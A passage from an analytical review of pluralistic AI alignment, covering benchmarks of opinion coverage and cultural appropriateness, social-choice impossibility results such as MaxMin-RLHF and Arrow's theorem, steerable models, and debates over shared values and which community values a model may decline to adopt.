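The vote counts are partly estimates too. Reddit publishes only a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so a comment with ten upvotes and five downvotes has the same score as one with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes. The researchers estimated the separate counts from the share of upvotes on the whole post. A vote also doesn't show whether someone agreed with a comment or just found it funny.

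PERSPECTRA tests whether models can recognize when two passages express the same opinion, a skill that coverage measures depend on. Nie and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each Kialo opinion in five ways, using the style of related Reddit comments. They then mixed several rewrites into one paragraph and had models count the distinct opinions. The best model, QwQ-32B, was right 36% of the time. On the 47 paragraphs that all 12 models got wrong, 72% of the answers were too high, because the models counted reworded opinions as new ones. A judge model that made this error would give a chatbot credit for covering several opinions when it had only reworded one.

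The models were better at matching a rewrite to its original opinion (up to 85%) and at deciding which side most of a paragraph supported (up to 76%). In the paragraph task, they often made mistakes when the passage began by conceding a point to the other side. A reply such as "a care home offers more independence, but she is your mother" could mislead them.

Nie and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that people clearly outperformed every model. People counted the opinions correctly in 44% of paragraphs, but their counts were off by 1.01 on average, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o mini. One model also matched 95.0% of passages to the correct side of the debate, compared with 94.3% for people. Since people agreed with the answer key on fewer than half of the paragraphs, the number of opinions in a text may itself be open to dispute.

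### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

To test models on the personal questions people bring to them, Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and readers say who was in the wrong and why. Much of this forum is probably in models' training data, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each story without the forum's style. They kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the same model never identified as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human verdicts each. The models judged these retellings, while the human verdicts were on the original posts, but a separate check found that readers of the two versions understood the main facts alike.

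The researchers put each dilemma to ten models as many times as people had judged it, then compared how often people and models judged the behaviour acceptable. The gap between the two shares, which for two options is the total variation distance, averaged 25 percentage points for GPT models and 28 for Claude models. Pooling the answers of all ten models reduced it to 22. Assigning the models ages and genders typical of the forum's users did no better than the best single models.

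The models did well where people mostly agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, which are also the ones people are most likely to want advice about, GPT models were off by about 34 points, often because they gave the same verdict nearly every time.

Russo and colleagues then compared the reasons people and models gave. A model trained on ValuePrism extracted the values in every explanation, and the researchers sorted 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of their value mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The extraction model may have missed values that people expressed indirectly, but it processed both sets of explanations in the same way.

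To narrow the gap, the researchers developed Dynamic Moral Profiling:

1. For each topic, such as family or work, they estimate how often people's explanations mention each value.
2. For each answer they need, they draw a profile at random from those frequencies, for example mostly honesty with some care and fairness.
3. They give the model the dilemma and the profile, and ask for a verdict and a reason based on it.

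The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement, and the models' top ten values fell to 51.3% of mentions. Profiles drawn in the same way from six broad moral foundations didn't help, so the gain probably depends on the more specific values, not just on varying the prompt.

The first profiles came from the same discussions the researchers used for testing. On 300 new dilemmas from the forum, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, a reduction of 54.2%. This second result is the better guide to what the method can do, though it still comes from one English-speaking forum.

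The reported drop in the gap for the most divided dilemmas, from 31 points to 5, looks too good. With 32 answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss by about 7 points through chance alone. The figure could be right if those dilemmas had many more verdicts than average, or if the researchers calculated this gap differently from the others.

A user normally sees one reply, so Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into a single explanation that covered a range of views. One hundred people rated these explanations as more pluralistic than ordinary ones, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time.

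### Questions that a translated test would leave out

Parrish and colleagues built Pluralis from prompts written by teams in Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, each drawing on its own laws, religions and customs. A test translated from an American original would cover only the dangers and insults that Americans thought of. Each prompt combines a short text with an image, and neither is a problem alone. Raters judge the safety and cultural appropriateness of a model's response separately. For example, one prompt combines "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost like the phrase for attending a funeral, so answering yes would be safe but culturally inappropriate. Another example is packing an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore, which would be illegal.

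The dataset has 6,448 prompts, and fewer than 1% of the text-image combinations appear in more than one country's set. The teams wrote the prompts in English, mostly from templates such as "Should I...", and native speakers then translated them. This makes the countries easier to compare, but real users phrase things less neatly and mix languages. The Korean team also rewrote some of its prompts as realistic social situations.

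These are the shares of answers that the automated judges considered culturally inappropriate for Singapore, for three models that Parrish and colleagues keep anonymous:

| | English | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 33% | 23% | 21% |
| Model B | 17% | 27% | 46% |
| Model C | 25% | 62% | 100% |

Models B and C did worse in Malay and Tamil than in English, which an English-only test would have missed. But the figures are very uncertain. Model C's grade in Tamil ranges from "excellent" to "poor" depending on which judge model's verdicts are used. Its answers may also have failed for reasons unrelated to culture, because 18–29% of the models' answers were badly ungrammatical or gibberish in languages other than English and Traditional Chinese.

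The automated judges' errors are partly systematic. For the models that broke the rules least often, the combined judges missed 61–68% of the violations that human raters had found. These models' low violation scores may therefore partly reflect violations the judges missed. Parrish and colleagues recommend using the automated judge for sorting and analysis and having local people make the final decisions.

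Local raters don't always agree with each other either. Agreement was almost perfect in Bangladesh and Singapore but only moderate in India, Pakistan and Taiwan (0.35 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect). The Hindi and Tamil raters in India were all Hindu, and Singapore's raters came from its Malay and Tamil communities, with none from the Chinese majority. If three such raters decide by majority vote, one community's standard can be mistaken for the whole country's.

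### What the tests don't cover

Wu and Bodhwani's survey makes the larger gaps visible. Its 38 classifications divide as follows:

| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The empty steerable cell may matter little, because people rarely ask a model to take the perspective of a whole population, and Wu and Bodhwani say that whether the cell is empty depends on how they classified the studies. The two empty Overton cells are more serious, because OvertonBench can show that a reply leaves out some Americans' views, but not whether it covers the range of opinion among, for example, Muslims in India or women over 60 in Brazil. A model could present every view common in a country and still portray each minority there as holding a single, stereotyped view.

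The filled cells are also weaker evidence than they look. A study counts towards the subgroup column even if it tested only one broad division, such as men and women, rather than many combined traits, and even if some groups had too few people.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a test that would fill the gap. Researchers would put the same contested question to several well-sampled groups, collect the views that members offer, and have each group mark which of them it considers relevant or defensible. They would also keep the disagreements about what is defensible. They could then score a reply's coverage and validity separately for each group, and a stereotype would earn no credit unless members of the group supported it. The test would be expensive because OvertonBench needed 1,208 participants to represent one country as a whole, and samples of that size for ten groups would take about 12,000.

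## Can one aligned model serve everyone?

Scoring a model separately for ten groups makes sense only if one model could do well with all ten. Several papers offer proofs that no model can, yet a handful of models already serve users all over the world. Much of the dispute arises because people mean different things by "one model". At least four claims go by that name:

| Claim | What it means | What would make it fail |
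|---|---|---|
| One reward function | Each response to a prompt has one score, whoever is asking | Groups value the same responses differently |
| One fixed behaviour | Everyone who sends the same prompt gets the same answer, or an answer drawn from the same mix | No answer is acceptable to every group |
| One set of weights | Everyone uses the same trained model, but instructions or facts about the user can change its answers | The model follows instructions badly, or nobody can tell it which ones apply |
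| One shared set of values | Every community can accept certain principles | Some communities reject the principles or interpret them in incompatible ways |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A developer can learn a separate reward function for each group and still train a model that gives everyone the same compromise answer. A steerable model built by relabelling, such as CoSAlign's, has one set of weights but behaves differently under each safety config. Two communities can use the same weights while sharing few values.

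One invented case that helps test the proofs is a hospital chatbot that explains test results to patients. An 82-year-old mother asks it about her scan, which shows a cancer that her doctors can't cure. Members of community 1 believe that a patient who asks must hear the truth at once, but members of community 2 believe that nobody may give a patient such news directly and that her family should hear it first.

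### Why one score can't fit both communities

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward function must misrepresent groups with different preferences. They assume that each group chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and that a response's score is a weighted sum of features. These features describe only the prompt and the response, so nothing in the input identifies the group.

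In the earlier example about where the mother should live, two groups made up 60% and 40% of the labellers and preferred response A with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Applied to them, the proof runs as follows:

1. With unlimited data, the reward model learns the pooled probability, 0.58.
2. This differs from each group's own probability. For two groups, the difference is ε(1 − η), where ε is the distance between the groups (0.8 here) and η is the group's share of the labellers. It is 0.32 for the larger group and 0.48 for the smaller one.
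3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a small change in the reward model's weights can change the probabilities only slightly. A gap in the probabilities therefore implies a gap in the weights of at least ε(1 − η)/4D, where D is the maximum size of the features.
4. A language model trained on the wrong scores earns less, by a group's own standard, than one trained on that group's scores. The shortfall has a minimum that rises with the square of the gap in the scores.

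With more than two groups, ε measures how much further a group is from some comparison group than any other group is, and the proof works only if ε is positive. The published theorem contains ε(1 − η), but the proof sketch squares the gap, which would give [ε(1 − η)]². In both versions, the shortfall is positive and grows as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on choices that GPT-4 made while simulating two groups of users. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

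Their remedy has two parts. An algorithm first sorts labellers into clusters by assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refitting the models, and repeating until the clusters settle. Training then looks for the language model π that does best by the group it serves worst:

maximise over π: (lowest average score that any group gives π) − β × (distance from the original model)

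At each step, software finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the language model in that group's favour. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The rule is that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

In a test with the small model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated labels favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but wordy reviews, while the max-min method produced positive, short ones. In a larger test, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, using each group's criteria. The max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's criteria and 60% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward on data with a ten-to-one majority won 55% and 45%. The test used only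 50 prompts, so any one difference could be due to chance, but the smaller group did better under the max-min method in all three pairs of groups.

A review can easily be both short and positive, so in the GPT-2 test a single behaviour could satisfy everyone once training took the minority's preferences into account. In the hospital example, no single behaviour satisfies both communities. If the chatbot tells a share p of the patients who ask, community 1 approves of a share p of its answers and community 2 approves of a share 1 − p. The lower of these two approval rates is highest at p = ½. Setting aside the penalty for distance from the original model, the max-min solution is therefore to toss a coin for each patient, which neither community would accept.

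The method also has to compare scores between groups, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives no basis for doing so. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. A developer has to choose a common scale some other way, and that choice affects which groups the method helps.

### When no answer is acceptable to everyone

Replacing the single reward doesn't help if every possible behaviour is unacceptable to someone. Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that this happens whenever cultures disagree morally. They define a function M for each group g, with M_g(c, a) = 1 if the group finds action a acceptable in context c and 0 if it doesn't. A model is universally aligned if every action it might take is acceptable to every group:

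π(a | c) > 0 implies M_g(c, a) = 1 for all g

They assume that each group's judgements are consistent, that at least two groups disagree about some action in some context, and that the model can't avoid the problem by refusing to act. They conclude that no single policy can align with all groups.

The conclusion holds in the hospital case. The chatbot breaks community 2's rule if there is any chance it tells the mother when she asks, and community 1's if there is any chance it doesn't.

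But the second assumption is too weak to support the general claim. Suppose both communities would accept a chatbot that first asks the mother how much she wants to know and who should be with her. They still disagree about telling her outright, which meets the assumption, but a model that always asks first satisfies both. The proof needs the stronger assumption that in some context no action is acceptable to all groups. The third assumption also has a gap. Formally, it requires only that at least one group accept each thing the model does, so it allows the model to refuse if community 2 accepts silence.

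Habib and colleagues then consider a more extreme case, "strict intolerance", in which each of N groups accepts only its own action. If a policy chooses each action with probability 1/N, every group finds some of its choices unacceptable. Habib and colleagues present this policy as the result of maximising welfare and cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns voters who misreport their preferences. Neither welfare maximisation nor the theorem leads to equal probabilities. Under strict intolerance, total approval is the same whichever actions the model chooses, so always following one group's rule would maximise it just as well. Equal probabilities follow if the aim is to help the worst-off group, as in the max-min method.

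A third result allows partial approval. Each group gives its preferred action a score of 1 and every other action a lower score ε, and it accepts a model whose average score reaches a threshold τ. With equal probabilities, the average is ε + (1 − ε)/N, which falls below the threshold when

N > (1 − ε) / (τ − ε)

If ε is 0.2 and τ is 0.6, one model can just satisfy two groups, because each gives it an average of 0.6. With three groups the average falls to 0.47, and all of them reject the model. A compromise that works for a few groups can therefore fail for everyone as more join, unless they come to rate each other's preferred answers more highly.

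No one knows how often real communities have no acceptable answer in common. Ordinary preference data can't show this, because a labeller who picks "tell her family" over "tell her" might find both acceptable, or neither. Habib and colleagues recommend collecting all the answers each person would approve and any they would veto. A developer could then count the prompts where two communities approve none of the same answers, and look for new candidate responses to those prompts before concluding that the conflict is real.

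### What Arrow's theorem adds

Even if people can live with several answers, a developer may want a fair rule for choosing among them. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions when there are three or more options. Suppose three communities of equal size rank three ways of handling the mother's question:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
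|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | Tell her | Tell her family | Wait |
| Community 2 | Tell her family | Wait | Tell her |
| Community 3 | Wait | Tell her | Tell her family |

Two of the three communities prefer telling her over telling her family, two prefer telling her family over waiting, and two prefer waiting over telling her. These majority preferences form a cycle, so majority voting produces no ranking.

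Arrow's theorem also covers every other rule. He required a rule to work for any combination of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and not let any one person always get their way. He also required the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. No rule meets all four conditions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that a similar theorem applies when the rule only has to pick a winner, which is closer to what a chatbot does.

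A reward model always produces a ranking, because it gives each response a number, so it must break one of the conditions, and it breaks independence. If it were fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair in the table, it would give all three options the same score. If community 1 then moved "wait" from third place to second, the model would score telling the mother higher than telling her family, even though nobody had changed their mind about those two options. The ranking of two responses therefore depends on which other candidate responses the dataset includes.

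Real preference datasets contain a sample of people's judgments on a sample of questions, not everyone's full rankings. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) asks whether Arrow's result still applies to such samples. He restates Arrow's conditions so that they must hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. He also adds a convergence condition, which requires the aggregation rule to settle on an order for two options unless the population is split exactly in half. He doesn't need a separate ban on dictators, because a rule that uses only anonymous samples can't favour a particular person.

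The proof reduces the new problem to Arrow's. Qiu imagines a population divided into an odd number of equal blocks, where everyone in a block has the same ranking. An odd number of blocks can't tie on any pair, so with enough data the rule must settle on one ranking. It then behaves like an ordinary voting rule in which each block is a voter. If it met all the restated conditions, it would also meet Arrow's conditions, which is impossible.

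This version assumes that the model can learn any combination of rankings on different questions. Real models can't, since training that changes one answer also tends to change others. Qiu's stronger theorem allows for these links between answers. The impossibility remains if, on at least one question, the model can still rearrange three or more options in a cycle. He also shows that, without such a cycle, a rule can satisfy the conditions in at least some cases.

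The impossibility does not arise when there are only two options. In that case, majority voting comes close to maximising agreement with the population if the sample is large enough for the complexity of what the model can learn. A chatbot usually faces the harder case because it chooses among countless possible replies, even though each label in a preference dataset compares only two.

Arrow's theorem is weaker evidence against a universal model than it may seem, because it doesn't show that every rule is unjust or that all are equally bad. Conitzer and colleagues point to a large literature on what becomes possible when a rule partly relaxes one condition. A developer can choose which condition to relax and explain the choice, whereas someone who simply fits a reward model has relaxed independence, perhaps without knowing it.

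### If the model knows whom it is serving

All three arguments concern a single score, behaviour or ranking for everyone. A steerable model can give each community its own answer, using account settings, a system prompt or what the user says. That changes how far each proof applies:

| Result | Each community gets its own answer | One decision binds both communities |
|---|---|---|
| Single-reward impossibility | No longer applies, because scores can depend on the community | Separate scores are possible, but someone must decide how to combine them |
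| *Mission Impossible* | Applies only if people object to what members of other communities hear | Applies if no option is acceptable to both |
| Arrow's theorem | Doesn't apply between communities, but still applies within each one | Applies if there are three or more options |

If the reward model's input includes the community, training no longer has to average opposite preferences. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how much this can help. In its simplest example, half of the users get a benefit of 1 from response A and nothing from B, and the other half get the reverse. Any fixed mix of A and B gives an average benefit of ½, but a model with access to each user's type gives everyone a benefit of 1.

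Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), handles the harder case in which groups overlap. The mother might count as a woman, a person over 80 and a member of community 2, but she gets only one answer. Training separately on every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K separate problems, each with very little data. GLHF instead learns one policy from a single comparison per person. Brodkey and colleagues judge it by distortion, which is the benefit a group would get from the best fixed mix of answers for that group, divided by the benefit it actually gets. With enough data, the distortion for every group is at most

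(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

Here β measures how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. The limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5. The limit rises with β because very consistent choices show which response a person prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it.

Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to compare GLHF with a method that gives everyone the same mix. Distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with the other method, so that group got 93% of the benchmark benefit instead of 78%.

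Two conditions limit how far this result applies to values. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the information about users is unrelated to their preferences, no method can guarantee a better limit than the one above. Demographic labels may often be nearly as uninformative, since they only weakly predicted people's judgements in DIVE. The calculation also counts only the benefit people get from their own answers. That assumption fits coffee better than values, because few people mind what a stranger drinks.

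People do care what a hospital chatbot tells strangers. If members of community 2 object only when their own relatives get the news directly, a model that knows the patient's community can satisfy everyone. If they think it cruel to tell any patient, giving community 1 a different answer still violates their rule, and no model can satisfy everyone. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) observe in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* that communities often assert their norms over outsiders, as when environmental groups lobby for laws that bind everyone.

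Even letting each community decide for its own members has a drawback in such cases. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that giving people the final say over their own affairs can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. Suppose members of community 1 care most that community 2's patients hear the truth, and members of community 2 care most that community 1's patients don't. If each community decides for itself, community 1's patients hear the truth and community 2's don't. Both communities would prefer the opposite, in which each gives up its own rule to override the other's. Few people would recommend that outcome, so the example may be an argument for local control and against satisfying every preference people have about others.

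A model that adapts to each user also has drawbacks that the theorems leave out. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think, and reports calls to limit it. A patient may also disagree with her community, so if the hospital's records assign the mother to community 2, the chatbot could withhold news she wants to hear.

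### When one decision binds both

Steering can't help if the mother has a son in community 1 and a daughter in community 2. She either learns about the cancer or she doesn't, and the chatbot's knowledge of both children's values doesn't change that.

One model must often serve several people who want different things. In a 2022 forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller imagines a domestic robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Their interests partly conflict, so the robot can't please them all. Miller thinks alignment researchers concentrate on one user or on all of humanity and neglect the many situations in between. The same problem arises when a model moderates a shared forum, sets a school's menu or drafts a city's budget.

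Someone then has to choose a rule. The family could look for an option that both children accept, follow the mother's wishes, go with the majority, take turns, or leave the decision to the doctor. Better preference data would help with the first two by showing what each person finds acceptable and what the mother wants, but it can't establish that her wishes should outweigh her children's.

Habib and colleagues therefore want developers to treat alignment as a problem of governing disagreement. They propose testing how a model behaves when no answer is acceptable to everyone, including whether it violates minorities' rules more often than the majority's and whether it discloses the conflict. The proposal is sensible even though their general proof is incomplete, because some conflicts meet the stronger condition.

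### Do communities need to share any values?

Leibo and colleagues trace the search for one universally aligned model to an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. According to this axiom, rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on one correct set of beliefs and values. An influential example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

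Leibo and colleagues treat the axiom as optional, like Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to obtain other consistent geometries. They also doubt that it is true. Many moral disagreements have survived more education, information and debate. People also find it hard to tell which of their own rules are essential for cooperation and which are arbitrary, because their community punishes them for breaking either kind. Societies hold together anyway, through courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise. On this view, developers should ask how people can live together, and judge a model by whether it behaves appropriately in each setting. They call this the appropriateness framework, and it has four design principles:

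- **Contextual grounding:** the model has information about the situation, such as the place, people's social roles and local customs.
- **Community customization:** communities shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation:** the model keeps learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- **Polycentric governance:** users, app developers, platforms and regulators each have authority over part of the model's behaviour.

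Leibo and colleagues argue that a model with one standard for every setting has to suit the least forgiving setting, which makes the model bland. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from technical support. This is an argument against one fixed behaviour, but it still allows for one set of weights. They also say that many specialised models could start from the same base model.

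In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues adopt the same four principles for AI that actively helps people flourish. They include people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the principles have some appeal across companies, but the endorsement isn't fully independent because Krier also worked on the earlier paper.

Leibo and colleagues question the distinction between fact and opinion, arguing that communities also differ in what they accept as evidence. A hospital could adopt their four design principles without accepting this argument, because the two communities disagree about who should hear the scan result, and neither disputes what the scan shows.

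Defenders of shared values don't have to accept the Axiom of Rational Convergence either. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, assumes that reasonable people will go on disagreeing. He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't persuade everyone else, and that building it into powerful AI would impose it on them. He looks instead for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different reasons accept the same principles for a particular purpose. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights. Some people support these rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see them as a contract between citizens and the state or as a proven way to reduce harm. He cites justifications from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

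He gives three reasons why each society's own principles aren't enough. A society may widely support practices that oppress some of its members. Decent groups with different moral codes still come into conflict. And AI, like the internet, may be too global a technology to divide neatly along national lines.

In another defence, a reader named Charlie replied to Miller that aligned AI could simply make the improvements nearly everyone would welcome, such as stopping people from dying of cancer. Miller answered that people agree less than it seems, since societies don't even agree to fund much research into longer lives, and many people regard death as natural and good. But he also acknowledged some consensus, for example that murder is worse than assault and assault worse than theft. Charlie and Miller could both be right, because people can agree about which outcomes are bad and still disagree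 about what anyone should do to prevent them.

The best argument for a shared core is that even a model communities can customise needs limits on what they can ask for. Leibo and colleagues accept this. In their design, the company that provides the base model maintains fundamental safety guardrails, and communities work within them. They describe such common rules as practical tools that particular societies developed to keep the peace, not as timeless truths. Gabriel's consensus doesn't depend on timeless truths either, so on this point the two positions differ more in how they justify the shared core than in what a developer should build. Neither position specifies which limits to set or who should set them.

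Critics reply that a core thin enough for everyone to accept will settle few real cases. Both communities in the hospital could sign a charter that promises dignity, honesty and respect for families, then give the mother opposite answers. Gabriel cites a real example, in which a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy) but differed on what these meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus "may be premature". He also concedes that rights not to be harmed have wide support but limited scope, while rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support.

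Leibo and colleagues add that supposedly neutral principles carry the cultural assumptions of whoever wrote them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes a related danger, that models may settle on safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must give way. A chatbot would be doing this if it answered the mother with general remarks about honesty and family.

The objection is fair, but it applies only to a core that is meant to settle everything. Both communities would probably agree that the chatbot mustn't send the mother's results to her employer. A core can rule out such actions and leave the rest to a fair procedure.

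One of the two kinds of procedure Gabriel considers is Rawls's thought experiment of choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing your own beliefs or place in society. People who didn't know which community they would belong to might want the hospital to ask every patient, on admission, who should hear bad news. That would resolve many cases, and a steerable model could follow the answers. But members of community 2 could object that the rule already gives priority to individual choice, which is community 1's value.

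The other kind is democratic, with people discussing the principles and voting on them. Gabriel thinks this gives the result a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument can't. It also brings back the problems of social choice, because someone has to decide who votes, whether individuals or states count equally, and which options appear on the ballot.

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by building for a smaller setting. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) classifies alignment by what the model learns (knowledge, skills or behaviour), whether what it learns applies always or only in certain contexts, and whether the audience is one person, a small group, a community or everyone. Varshney and colleagues suggest narrowing the scope until few value conflicts remain. For instance, a company's travel assistant can require a manager's approval before booking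 a flight without taking a position on anything else.

Their main example is less convincing. They imagine a mental health counselling system that emphasises individual needs in the United States and family and social harmony in China. A country is still a very broad scope, as the range of values within each country in the YouGov survey suggests. Varshney and colleagues don't explain in detail how to choose the right scope, and some conflicts would remain however narrow it was, since a chatbot built only for the mother's family would still have to serve both her son and her daughter.

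## Which community values should a model refuse to adopt, and who decides?

Some people hold views that a developer may not want any model to promote, however narrow its audience. Some respondents to the Integrated Values Survey think that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to jobs than women. Agarwal and colleagues turned these answers into training data for PLURAL the same way as all the others.

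In an invented example, a shop owner has one vacancy and two equally qualified applicants, a man and a woman. If the example came from a respondent who thinks men have more right to jobs, the preferred response would advise hiring the man. In their ethics statement, Agarwal and colleagues say they don't impose their own values on the dataset and leave decisions about conflicting or controversial values to "the alignment community".

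### A record of a view, or a lesson in it?

There is a good case for keeping such answers. If the researchers had removed them, they would have made a contested moral choice for 20 countries, and users of the dataset might never have noticed. The dataset would also have made some countries look more egalitarian than they are. Nobody could have used it to study who holds these views, or to check whether a model has picked them up. Even a campaigner for equal hiring might want a model that can accurately explain her opponents' views.

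The case against starts from how developers use preference data. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes descriptive datasets, which capture many people's beliefs, from prescriptive ones, which encode a single belief. A study of how different people perceive online hate is descriptive, while labels that enforce a platform's hate-speech policy are prescriptive. PLURAL's survey answers are descriptive, but DPO trains on both kinds of data in the same way, so the shop owner's example would train the model to recommend discrimination.

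A developer can keep the record without training on it in this way. They could reserve the examples for testing, or state the respondent's view in the prompt so that the model learns to represent the view when asked rather than hold it by default. They could also use Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model to predict how particular people answer. But PLURAL is public, and its users can train on the chosen and rejected responses without taking these precautions.

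The evaluation has the same problem as the training. Agarwal and colleagues count a model as better aligned when its scores move closer to a country's GLOBE profile, so less egalitarian advice would improve the result for a country that scores low on gender egalitarianism. They acknowledge this conflict and ask whether such advice would represent a culture faithfully or reproduce a harmful bias. The base model's safety training may have limited how much their models moved on this dimension, but another developer could start from a model without that training.

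### A satire about satisfying every community

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, March 2026) takes this way of measuring success to an absurd extreme. The paper is a satire, like Jonathan Swift's 1729 proposal to feed Irish infants to the rich. It is written in the voice of a company that selects people, mostly the elderly, and grinds them into food. The company's product, ValueMulch, adapts the selection to each community's values.

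The company uses familiar methods, fine-tuning a model on past selections, optimising it on community feedback and giving it a constitution for each community. It then compares the share of each group that the model selects with the share that the community wants selected. Across 32 invented communities, ValueMulch matches local preferences better than the leading general models, and the errors in the sample results are no more than four percentage points. The model's output describes the process as "a meaningful return to nature" in communities that honour the elderly, and as a responsible use of resources in communities that consider them a burden.

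The data are part of the satire, so the paper is not evidence of how real models behave. Hong and colleagues argue that a measure of agreement can't show whether an action is acceptable. An error of zero would only mean that the system killed exactly the people the community wanted killed. In a footnote, they say more cautiously that they don't think all alignment work is evil, but they suspect that treating values as a technical problem is not enough if it lets a technology do harm.

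Few researchers propose local agreement as the only standard. In CoSAlign, the provider reviews each customer's safety config before using it. Leibo and colleagues keep basic safety guardrails that communities can't remove, and Sorensen and colleagues restrict Overton pluralism to reasonable views. Any of these limits would presumably exclude mulching, so the satire does not refute pluralistic alignment as its main advocates describe it.

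ValueMulch is a better criticism of how researchers measure success. Tests of distributional pluralism reward a closer match to a population's opinions, whatever those opinions are, so a team that reports only that score has not shown that its model behaves well. ValueMulch also has a safety test, in which the model must refuse disallowed requests and cite the correct section of the community's constitution. The model passes because the constitution allows mulching. A provider's review of configs would fail in the same way if it checked only whether the customer had authorised them.

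The fictional company also discards complaints as outliers and replaces them with answers from simulated personas. Real projects remove inconsistent labellers and fill gaps with simulated people for better reasons, but either step can remove the objections that matter most. The company doesn't let anyone choose to have no mulching system, either. Preference data have a similar limitation, because a labeller who compares two outputs of a hiring model can't record that the employer shouldn't use a hiring model.

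Mulching is less useful for deciding where to set a limit, because almost everyone rejects it. The shop owner's case is harder because many people would consider the advice plain discrimination, while others would see a ban on it as foreigners overruling their view of the family.

### Four sources of limits

A limit can come from the law, from the company that provides the model, from the organisation that builds an application on it, or from international human-rights standards. A community has different ways to challenge each one:

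| Limit | Who sets it | How a community could contest it |
|---|---|---|
| National law | Legislatures and courts | Elections, lobbying and lawsuits, where these are open to it |
| The model provider's fixed rules | The provider's staff | Feedback, public criticism, or a different provider |
| An application's own rules | The business or public body that runs it | Complaints, or a different application |
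| Human-rights standards | Governments, through declarations and treaties | Its own government and human-rights bodies, though companies decide how their models apply the standards |

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these in three tiers. In the first, the model provider must restrict responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content and threats of violence, and nobody can lift these restrictions. In the second, the model provider or the application provider adds rules based on its own values, such as requiring the model to present several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis. In the third, users choose what they like within those bounds. A user could have a rude or sarcastic assistant, but not one that produces threats.

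This arrangement makes clear who is responsible for each rule, but it doesn't settle the shop owner's case. Hiring the man because he is a man is illegal in many countries, yet a chatbot that recommends it may not itself be breaking the law. The provider would then decide at the second tier, based on its own values. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully specified the principles for assigning rules to tiers.

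Using the law as the first tier also means that a government that bans criticism of its leaders could require every provider to block it, even for citizens who object to the ban. None of the tiers is set aside for communities. A church or a village could lobby for a law, build its own application, or leave its members to set their individual preferences. If it has the skill and computing power, it could also run an openly available model, where nobody can easily enforce the provider's rules.

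### What the companies' rules allow

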